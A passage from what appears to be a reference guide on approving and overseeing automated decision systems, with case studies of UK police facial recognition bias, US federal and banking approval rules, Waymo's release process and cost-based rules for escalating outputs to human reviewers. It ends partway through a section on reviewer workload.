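UK police can compare a photograph of an unknown person with about 19 million custody images in the Police National Database. The system lists possible matches, which officers review. Forces run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

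The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) tested the Cognitec software on images of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs. Sensitivity here is the share of searches for people in the database that find the right person. The false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return a wrong person.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity: Asian / Black / White | False positive rate: Asian / Black / White | False positive rate: Black women |
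|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% / 86.9% / 91.3% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% / 96.8% / 96.9% | 0.2% / 0.6% / 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% / 99.2% / 98.7% | 4.0% / 5.5% / 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 100% / 99.5% / 99.1% | 18.6% / 23.7% / 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 100% / 99.8% / 99.7% | 43.7% / 51.0% / 11.6% | 71.6% |

Changing the cut-off also changes which gap is larger. At 0.90, there are no false positives, but sensitivity is 11 percentage points lower for Black people than for Asian people. At 0.80, sensitivity is almost equal, but false positive rates differ by more than five points. On these images, 0.85 looks like a reasonable compromise.

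The Laboratory counted a system as equitable if the differences between groups were not statistically significant. At 0.85, the false positive gap met this condition. But the test included only 60 Black women, and a larger test might have shown that their higher false positive rate, 1.2%, was not due to chance.

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women, a ratio of almost 100. That ratio is unstable because the standard error for white women was about as large as their rate, which suggests that their false matches all came from one volunteer. The gap of nearly ten percentage points is much more reliable, with a margin of error of about five points.

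A false positive harms the person whose custody photograph appears in the results, since police may treat them as a suspect. How this harm is spread across groups depends partly on whose faces police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would wrongly appear as the top match at a cut-off of 0.70 if searches followed the pattern of arrests. Black women accounted for about 1% of the arrests used but 9% of the wrong top matches, while white men accounted for 69% of the arrests and 29% of the wrong top matches.

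#### Raising and restoring the cut-off

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the test was published. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the cut-off enough to greatly reduce the bias, then reversed the decision the following month after forces complained, according to council documents reported by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The higher cut-off had reduced the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match.

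According to the documents, forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". This could be serious, because a lost match may mean that police fail to identify a violent offender. The fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory test, raising the cut-off from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of correct matches and removed every false one. But the test images were generally good, and correct matches from blurred CCTV images would probably score lower. Police could have checked a sample of the lost matches against the outcomes of investigations, then weighed the correct ones against the false ones as in the earlier calculation.

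The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which cut-off was in use. The Home Office says that, at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in more than 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at cut-offs of about 0.80 or lower, where false positive rates differ between groups.

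Critics objected to the secrecy as well as the bias. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it disappointing that nobody had told the data protection regulator about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Ministers had known about the bias since October 2024, according to a Home Office answer in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics*. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of police facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

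The Home Office's main defence is that a trained user and an investigating officer must check every possible match. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, although nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match. Human checks can reduce the harm only if officers reliably reject false matches, and they do not make the software's error rates equal between groups.

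#### What followed in 2026

A police inspectorate review published in November 2026 found that retrospective facial recognition software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to the Guardian's account as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead needing further enquiries.

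A week earlier, the government had announced plans for a law on police facial recognition. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promised independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plans in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who would decide whether a particular use was effective and acceptable.

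The Home Office had expected replacement software to be operational in 2026, but it will now be available to forces from 2027. The Home Office describes the new software as "without bias", though in an earlier summary it said more carefully that the software "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". The old software also had a setting with no false positives for any group, but police chose a lower one because it produced more leads. The planned bias tests will therefore offer little protection unless they cover the cut-off police use and police are required to repeat them before changing it.

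## Who approves a system for use?

The approver decides whether an organisation should use a system, because test results do not settle that question. The approver signs a statement either that the system met every criterion, or that it missed a named criterion and the approver accepts the shortfall for stated reasons.

An agency can accept a shortfall without lowering the pass mark. If the claims system reaches a sensitivity of 80% instead of the required 85%, the agency can grant an exception and record both the failure and the name of the person who accepted it. Anyone who reads the file later can see what the agency knew, and the next version still has to reach 85%.

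An organisation should decide before testing which criteria allow exceptions and who may grant them. Some criteria should allow none, such as the rule that one unapproved payment in testing blocks an agent's release. In other cases an exception is the better decision, because a system that misses its pass mark may still outperform current practice. Every exception needs an end date, or it can become the normal standard without anyone deciding that it should.

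### Why the developer should not be the only judge

Developers know their system best, and approvers need their tests. But developers have often spent months on the system, they choose what to measure, and they tend to look for faults they already thought of. Epic's first sepsis model did much worse in outside researchers' tests than in the company's own, partly because Epic had defined sepsis in a way that favoured the model. This can happen without dishonesty. Someone who had not built the model was more likely to ask whether its definition of sepsis made sense in a hospital.

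An independent judge may misunderstand how the system works, so they need the developer's evidence and the chance to question the people who produced it.

### What US federal agencies must do before approval

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for approving AI in US federal agencies. The current rules are in its 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including detecting fraud and deciding whether people remain eligible for benefits. If a federal agency ran the claims system, these requirements would therefore presumptively apply.

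Before putting a high-impact system into use, the agency has to:

1. Test the system in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world. If the agency can't see a vendor's code or model, it can query the system and examine the outputs, or give the vendor test data and collect the results.
2. Write an impact assessment. This covers the system's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and a schedule for reassessment.
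3. Have an independent reviewer examine the assessment. This person works for the agency but took no part in development, and examines the case for the system instead of its single outputs.
4. Obtain a signature from the person who accepts the risk, after giving that person the reviewer's comments.

A vendor that is given the test data could submit the best of several runs, as vendors could in Ontario's test of AI scribes. OMB also sets no pass marks, so an agency could follow every step and still approve an inaccurate system.

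The independent reviewer cannot block approval. OMB wants agencies to place the power to accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level" and encourages them to give it to officials who answer for the results of the work the AI supports. These officials understand what the agency loses by waiting, but they also have the strongest reasons to want the system running. The main safeguard is the reviewer's written comments, because if the official who signs the approval disregards them, there is a record of it.

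Only the agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement, and the officer may not delegate this power. The officer must conclude in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary.

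Pilot programs are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, although agencies should still apply the requirements where practicable. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document compliance for all other high-impact uses, and had to "safely discontinue" any that did not comply.

#### Compliance since the deadline

More than 85% of the high-impact uses that agencies had deployed lacked some of the required risk information, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The figure comes from the 2025 inventories, which agencies began to publish in January 2026, so it reflects the situation before the deadline.

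After the deadline, FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, contacted 28 agencies. The table shows some of the results from its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the risk entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
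| Labor | Reported no active non-compliant uses; listed one high-impact use |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the high-impact label from one use; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all requirements |
| Energy | Removed the high-impact label from both of its deployed high-impact uses |
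| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Published no update and did not reply |

FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares the update Homeland Security published in July with the January version. The border agency had removed the high-impact label from a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and had deleted the risk information it had entered. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had moved a licence plate tool back to "pilot", although it had been operational since September 2025. ICE had also retired a score, in use since 2019, that estimated whether noncitizens would abscond, but it is unclear whether the deadline prompted this.

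In January, FedScoop reported that ICE was also using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs, while the app's impact assessment was incomplete.

These inventories are weak evidence of good approval decisions. Agencies write the entries themselves, and a completed entry does not show that the test was sound or that the signatory read the reviewer's comments. The inventories also show that agencies can avoid the requirements by deciding that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact. The official who decides this has to notify the chief AI officer in writing, which is much easier than obtaining a waiver and renewing it every year. This may explain why waivers are rare. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, which had waived independent review for a document search tool that it did not class as high-impact.

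#### When is AI a "principal basis" for a decision?

In their 2025 inventories, agencies listed 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact but decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many agencies justified this by saying that the AI's output was not a principal basis for a decision.

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, extended this reasoning to hiring by advising agencies that AI used to help evaluate applicants is usually not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM argues that when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, the official's own work justifies the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy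 group, replied that an AI summary or recommendation will probably strongly influence who gets the job, yet the tool does not have to meet the minimum requirements.

OPM's argument is sound only if the official reviews the case independently, and an agency can test this. Under OMB's memorandum, a use can also count as high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. In the claims system, caseworkers read the 900 flagged claims, but nobody reads the other 9,100, so the system's output is the main basis for paying them. An agency that looked only at the flagged claims could wrongly conclude that people make all the decisions.

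One remedy is to let a second official overrule the label. The US tax authority's AI policy gives an official this power, along with responsibility for independent reviews and certifying pilots (IRS policy 10.24.1). The official can't sensibly overrule a label unless someone has assessed the system, but *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reported in September on a finding that the tax authority had not yet assessed the risks of some of its AI uses.

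### Effective challenge in banks

An independent reviewer may still be unqualified or easy to ignore. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued on 17 April 2026, addresses this problem for the statistical models that banks rely on, for example to estimate whether borrowers will repay. It recommends "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts who can get the model changed. Effective challenge has three conditions, and the benefits agency could fail any of them.

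| Condition | How the agency could fall short |
|---|---|
| Expertise | An auditor with no statistical training accepts the supplier's 94% precision figure, unaware that half the test claims were ineligible |
| Independence | A statistician finds the problem but reports to the manager who promised to launch the system in March |
| Standing | An outside consultant reports the problem, and nobody at the agency has to respond |

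M-25-21 requires its reviewer to be independent of development, but does not mention expertise or the standing to get changes made. An agency could add both by choosing a qualified reviewer and requiring the signatory to answer each of the reviewer's comments in writing.

The regulators write that the quality of validation, the process of checking whether a model performs as expected, depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank structures its risk department. This is reasonable for small organisations, which may have no separate department. But a separate reporting line makes it easier to deliver bad news, and the regulators mention conflicting incentives between developers and validators as something to manage.

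#### Use before validation is complete

Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. The regulators accept that an urgent business need may make this impossible. In that case, they advise the bank to pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and consider controls such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

This is a sensible exception, but the guidance sets no deadline for finishing the validation. Once a model is in daily use, people come to depend on it, and stopping it becomes harder to justify. An organisation that copies this rule should add a date when permission ends if the validation is not complete.

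#### Limits of the guidance and changes since 2011

SR 26-2 is not binding. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, though they may still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

They also exclude generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving". They therefore cover a credit-scoring model, but not a system that drafts letters to customers or an agent that makes payments. Banks must still choose suitable controls for these excluded systems under their general risk management. The three conditions do not depend on the technology, so a bank could still apply effective challenge to an agent.

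SR 26-2 replaced 2011 guidance that had no $30 billion threshold and called for banks to review each model at least once a year. Under SR 26-2, the timing and depth of validation can vary with a model's purpose and risk, and only "complex" quantitative methods now count as models. Effective challenge comes from the 2011 guidance, which based it on incentives, competence and influence.

### How Waymo approves a driving system

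Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has to approve each new release of its driving system. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, who work for Waymo, describe how the company does this and write that its approach could suit the whole industry. The title refers to the usual definition of safety in car engineering, which allows some risk as long as it is not unreasonable.

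| Criterion | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| System safety | Analysis of each hazard's likelihood and worst plausible harm, and completion of the resulting safety requirements |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack would be, and how severe its effects |
| Verification and validation | Test results for each requirement, and the risk from any requirement without a pass |
| Collision avoidance | Performance in conflicts that other road users cause, compared with a benchmark such as a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver |
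| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slow driving and vehicles that need recovery |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios, and performance against targets for priority rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Results from all criteria that involve pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders or motorcyclists |
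| High severity | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often staff discover new ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have dealt with every reported bug, judging each by its worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Open issues above "very low" risk, and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of the service for new risks, with power to suspend it partly or completely |

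Some of these criteria concern the company's work more than the car's driving. A release can perform well in simulation and still fail to meet them because staff have not finished analysing its hazards.

#### Who decides

Each assessment method has an owner, a technical expert who proposes targets and reports the results for each release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then decides whether to approve the release. It also approves the targets before each evaluation begins.

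The Board accepts or refuses each release and also decides which driving conditions to allow, how quickly to extend the release across the fleet, how many miles the fleet may drive, and how to divide those miles between cities. A mileage cap limits the harm if the prediction is wrong. Suppose a company predicts one serious injury per 10 million miles, but the true rate is one per million. At the true rate, the fleet would cause an average of 0.1 serious injuries over 100,000 miles and ten over 10 million miles. A cap of 100,000 miles gives staff time to notice the error, although the fleet may have too few collisions in that distance to reveal it.

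The Board weighs the twelve criteria together, without a formula, and none has formal priority. A single event can still block a release or restrict a running service, and Favarò and colleagues write that both have happened. Judging the criteria together lets experienced people notice a pattern, such as several narrow passes that all involve cyclists, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a release met its targets or the Board excused several failures.

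Favarò and colleagues don't publish the targets, arguing that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) reported that no such agreement existed in June 2025. A year later, participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, still described difficulty defining when a driving system is "safe enough", and none reported a generally effective solution.

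#### Independence inside one company

Everyone who decides on a release works for Waymo. To reduce bias, certified safety experts who did not develop or run the company's safety methods lead the writing of its safety case, the documented argument that these methods work. The methods' owners check the text for mistakes, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias.

The writers have expertise and some independence, but Favarò and colleagues do not give them a vote on releases, so their influence depends on whether the Board listens. An outside body with access to the targets and results could provide a stronger check. This is especially important because the people most at risk include pedestrians and cyclists who never agreed to take part.

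### An approval record for the claims system

The benefits agency needs a much shorter record, which fits on one page. Suppose it tests the classifier on 10,000 of last year's claims and gets the results used throughout this reference. Before the test, it decided that the director of benefits could grant an exception for sensitivity but not for the other criteria. For each criterion, the whole 95% confidence interval has to be within the limit.

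**Criteria and results**

| Criterion | Result | 95% confidence interval | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of at least 85% | 80% | 76% to 83% | No |
| Precision of at least 40% | 44% | 41% to 48% | Yes |
| Precision in groups A and B differs by at most 10 points | 0 points | −8 to +8 points | Yes |
| At least 98% of outputs stay the same with a new date format | 99.1% | 98.3% to 99.5% | Yes |

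**Decision**

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Approved use | Flagging claims that score above 70, for a caseworker to read before payment |
| Exception | Sensitivity is below 85%. Accepted because caseworkers without the system find only 70% of ineligible claims. Each month, caseworkers will also read 500 random claims that the system did not flag. |
| Independent review | A statistician from the audit office, who took no part in development, repeated the calculations. Comments attached. |
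| Dissent | The equality officer recommends refusal, because the system wrongly flags 8.7% of eligible claimants in group B and 2.0% in group A. |
| Answer to dissent | Caseworkers must read flagged claims before the normal payment date, so that a wrong flag does not delay payment. The supplier must report on ways to narrow the gap by 1 June 2027. |
| Limits | 1,000 claims in the first month, then all claims. Monitoring limits and the name of the stop authority attached. |
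| Signatory | Director of benefits, 1 March 2027 |
| Expiry | 31 August 2027, or sooner if anyone changes the model, the cut-off or the use. Without a new signature, claims return to manual processing. |

The dissent contains information that the criteria leave out. The agency chose precision as its measure of fairness, so a reader who saw only the first table would not learn of the gap in false positive rates.

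The director's reason for the exception also depends on how many of the flagged errors caseworkers catch, which the test did not measure. The system flags 80% of ineligible claims, but the agency stops a flagged claim only if a caseworker recognises that it is ineligible. If caseworkers missed one in eight of the ineligible claims they read, the agency would find 70% of all ineligible claims, the same as without the system. The director should therefore measure this, and could begin with the first month's 1,000 claims.

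## When should an output go to a person?

The approval record for the claims system requires every claim that scores above 70 to go to a caseworker. This is an escalation threshold, a rule for which outputs go to a person before they take effect. Referring more outputs can catch more errors but also creates more work, so an organisation has to compare the cost of a review with the errors it is likely to prevent.

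Suppose the benefits agency adds a second system, which reads claimants' letters and updates their records. It makes 10,000 updates a month. Each takes effect at once unless the system refers it to a caseworker.

### Deriving the escalation rule

The rule needs four quantities:

- p, the chance that the system's update is right (in the earlier cost formula, p was the chance that a claim was ineligible)
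- h, the chance that the decision is right after a caseworker has reviewed it
- C_r, the cost of a review
- C_e, the cost of an error

An update that takes effect without review has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_e. A review always costs C_r, and the reviewer is still wrong with probability 1 − h, so its expected cost is C_r + (1 − h) × C_e. Review is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_e > C_r + (1 − h) × C_e

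Dividing by C_e and rearranging gives

p < h − C_r / C_e

Suppose a 15-minute review costs €10, an error costs €200 on average, and caseworkers decide correctly 95% of the time. The agency should then refer updates with p below 0.95 − 10 / 200 = 0.90. At 0.90, reviewing an update and leaving it alone both cost €20 on average. At 0.80, leaving it alone costs €40, while reviewing it still costs €20.

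If the reviewer is always right, h is 1 and the rule becomes

p < 1 − C_r / C_e

This is Chow's rule, which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a classifier should decline to answer. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) likewise treats it as the special case where the second decision-maker makes no mistakes. With the agency's costs, Chow's rule gives a threshold of 0.95. An agency that assumed its caseworkers made no mistakes would refer updates with p between 0.90 and 0.95, although not referring them would cost less.

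#### Reviewers' accuracy on the cases they receive

The agency has to measure h on the letters it refers. Caseworkers may be right about 95% of ordinary letters but only 80% of referred ones, because those are more often illegible or contradictory. The threshold then falls to 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. If the agency kept it at 0.90, it would refer an update with p = 0.85. Review would cost €50, compared with €30 for acting on the update, and the decision would be less likely to be right.

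To measure h, the agency can have a careful independent assessor determine the right answer for a sample of past referrals, then count how often the caseworkers reached it. It should measure h separately at different levels of p, since the rule compares the system and the reviewer on the same case. A later section covers how accurate reviewers tend to be.

The rule also assumes that the only choices are to act or to ask this reviewer. If p is 0.60 and h is 0.62, a review isn't worth €10, but the update isn't safe to make either. It may be better to write back to the claimant or ask a specialist.

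### What breaks the rule

#### Miscalibrated confidence

The rule assumes that the system's probabilities are calibrated. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that a constant bias in these probabilities shifts the threshold by the same amount. If the letter system overstates its chance of being right by eight percentage points, a threshold of 0.90 lets through updates with as little as an 82% chance of being right. An update with a true p of 0.83 would then take effect at an expected cost of €34, when a review would have cost €20.

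An agency could avoid this problem by referring the least confident 12% of updates, whatever their stated probabilities. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that this selection depends only on how the updates rank by confidence, so inflated probabilities do no harm if they leave the ranking unchanged. But the agency can't tell from the ranking whether 12% is too many or too few.

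Better calibration does not guarantee better referrals either. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) therefore measures how accurate a model's probabilities are separately from how useful they are for choosing what to review. An agency can measure that usefulness by calculating what its referral rule would have cost on past cases.

#### Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

A system can be well calibrated on average and badly wrong about a particular kind of case. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 letters use a new form. The system gives each of these updates a probability of 0.98 but gets half of them wrong. That is 48 more errors than expected, which lowers overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so an overall calibration check would probably miss them. The escalation rule would refer none of these letters to a person.

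DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found a similar pattern in GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. They estimated its confidence from how readily it acted without asking a person. The estimate averaged 80% over all cases, close to the model's accuracy of 78%. But the model's confidence was 38 points too low for some loan applications and 27 points too high for some Wikipedia comments.

The agency therefore needs a rule that does not depend on confidence. It could refer to a person every letter that uses a form or language the acceptance test did not cover, or that lacks a required field.

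#### Unequal stakes

An average error cost of €200 can hide large differences between updates. The thresholds below use the same €10 review and 95% accurate reviewer.

| Update | Cost of an error | Refer when p is below |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone number | €20 | 0.45 |
| Postal address | €50 | 0.75 |
| Average update | €200 | 0.90 |
| Bank details | €2,000 | 0.945 |

With a single threshold of 0.90, a change of bank details with p = 0.92 would take effect without review, at an expected cost of €160, compared with €110 if it were reviewed. A change of telephone number with p = 0.85 would go to a caseworker at a cost of €11, compared with €3 if it were accepted without review.

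The threshold never exceeds h, however high the stakes. If the system has a 96% chance of being right about a bank account and the caseworker has a 95% chance, sending the letter to the caseworker makes the result slightly worse, so the agency needs a better check. Suppose telephoning the claimant costs €25 and gives the right answer 99.5% of the time. The threshold rises to 0.995 − 25 / 2,000 = 0.9825. The system's 96% is below that, so the agency should telephone the claimant.

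These calculations treat the reviewer's mistakes as being as harmful as the system's. If a caseworker's typical error is to delay a correct update and the system's is to pay a fraudster, the agency should compare the expected harm from each one's errors directly instead of using the short formula.

### Referring by consequence and at random

An organisation can refer some outputs because of what they would do, regardless of confidence. The agency might send a caseworker every update that

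- redirects a payment of more than €1,000
- stops a payment, which may do lasting harm
- concerns a claimant who has reported homelessness, serious illness or a death in the family

Such rules still work when the system is confidently wrong, because ordinary software can check the amount and the type of action. They also help when a rare error could do harm too great to estimate well. However, they send many correct updates to a reviewer. Review can also delay payment to the people least able to wait, so the agency should review their cases first.

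Random referral can catch errors that nobody anticipated. Suppose caseworkers check 200 random updates that the system would otherwise have made alone, with an average stated probability of 0.97. About six should be wrong. If caseworkers find 20, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, and the agency knows that the system is overconfident in the cases it does not refer. These checks might also reveal the new form, although 200 random letters would include only about two examples of it.

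### Learning when to defer

A single confidence threshold does not account for caseworkers being more accurate on some kinds of letter than others. Suppose the system has p = 0.85 for two letters. One is handwritten, and caseworkers get 98% of such letters right. The other concerns a foreign pension, and caseworkers get 75% of those right. With the average costs, the threshold is 0.93 for the handwritten letter and 0.70 for the pension letter, so the agency should refer only the handwritten one.

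"Learning to defer" means training a system to recognise these differences. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) adds "defer" to the answers a classifier can give. Training penalises wrong answers and deferrals separately, and the penalty for deferring depends on whether the human expert got that case right. The system learns to defer on cases where the expert does better and to answer the rest. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) extends this to several experts and suggests a penalty for deferring to each one that combines a charge for the expert's errors with a fixed fee. This is the same calculation as C_r + (1 − h) × C_e.

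The main obstacle is getting data on what the experts would have decided. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) addresses the expense of collecting these decisions for training. The learned pattern can also go out of date when experienced caseworkers leave. An agency with few past reviews would probably do better with a simple threshold and separate rules for the types of letter its staff find difficult.

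*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that some gains from training a language model to withhold answers came largely from the model answering questions better, rather than choosing better when to withhold an answer. A buyer should therefore compare a trained system with an equally accurate one that uses a plain threshold.

### Do language models escalate at the right point?

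DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. The model received a description of each case and the accuracy of a simple prediction rule, such as that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. It made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. For each model, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

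| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A figure over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right. An agency that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would move the threshold from 91% to 53% without anyone deciding to. Model size did not predict the threshold. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%).

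The researchers then told two models that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the right confidence threshold for acting under Chow's rule. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower expected loss.

| Instruction | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of costs | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
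| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Further training on worked examples raised Qwen3.5-9B's score to nearly 100%, including on a task it had not trained on. The model learned to apply the rule, but the training did not teach it to detect its own errors. The prompt still supplied the accuracy, so the model only had to copy that number and multiply it. When the researchers removed the number, the model made one up and its score fell to about 84%.

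All eight models are less capable than the best ones available in December 2026, which may choose better. But an organisation has little reason to leave the choice to the model when ordinary software can compare a tested probability with a threshold. The organisation can change that threshold without retraining anything. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) applies such a threshold to support requests and uses agreement between several predictions as one sign of confidence.

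Agents complicate this decision because they can stop at any step of a task. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly estimates its chance of eventually succeeding and hands over to a stronger model when that estimate falls too low. How much a handover helps, to a model or to a person, depends on whether the agent's estimates are calibrated.

### One reader or two in Sweden's MASAI trial

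Escalation can also determine how many people examine a case. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could identify the women who needed only one reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The software gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Examinations that the software failed to process received standard double reading, which is a sensible default because a missing score is not evidence of low risk.

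The first four rows below come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The sensitivity and specificity figures come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

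| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI support found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The result for interval cancers is less clear. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer, which is correct as a count, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening led to at most 20% more interval cancers, but it did not show a reduction.

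*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports an interim analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group. The analysis shows why the score was useful for deciding which screenings to send to a second reader.

| Risk score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
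| 8 to 9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Suppose a second reader finds one more cancer for every ten that the first reader finds. Finding one more cancer would then take about 10,000 extra readings among scores of 1 to 9, but only about 150 among scores of 10.

The researchers also fixed a safety limit in advance. They could have halted the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to three cancers per 1,000 women. The actual rate was 6.1. The limit was lenient, since standard screening found about five per 1,000.

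MASAI does not show that triage alone caused the improvement, because radiologists in the AI group also saw the risk scores, and the software marked suspicious areas in images that scored 8 or more. The trial also does not support letting software clear women without a reader, because at least one radiologist examined every mammogram. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. Radiologists also rejected much of the software's advice, recalling only 38.9% of the women whose examinations it ranked in roughly the top 1% for risk, despite instructions to recall them all except for obvious false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) notes that the trial's endpoints did not include breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm).

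The meaning of a score of 10 may also change when the software changes. In Norwegian screening data, the version used in MASAI gave that score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*. Both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. After an update, a screening programme should therefore recheck how many women and how many cancers fall on each side of the threshold.

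### Can reviewers keep up?

A threshold is useful only if people have time to review the cases it refers. If the letter system refers 12% of its 10,000 monthly updates and each review takes 15 minutes, caseworkers need 300 hours a month for 1,200 reviews. Over 20 working days, that is 60 reviews, or 15 hours of work, a day.

Now suppose the agency issues a new form, the system becomes less confident, and referrals triple to 180 a day for five days, then return to 60. The table assumes that caseworkers take letters in the order they arrive.

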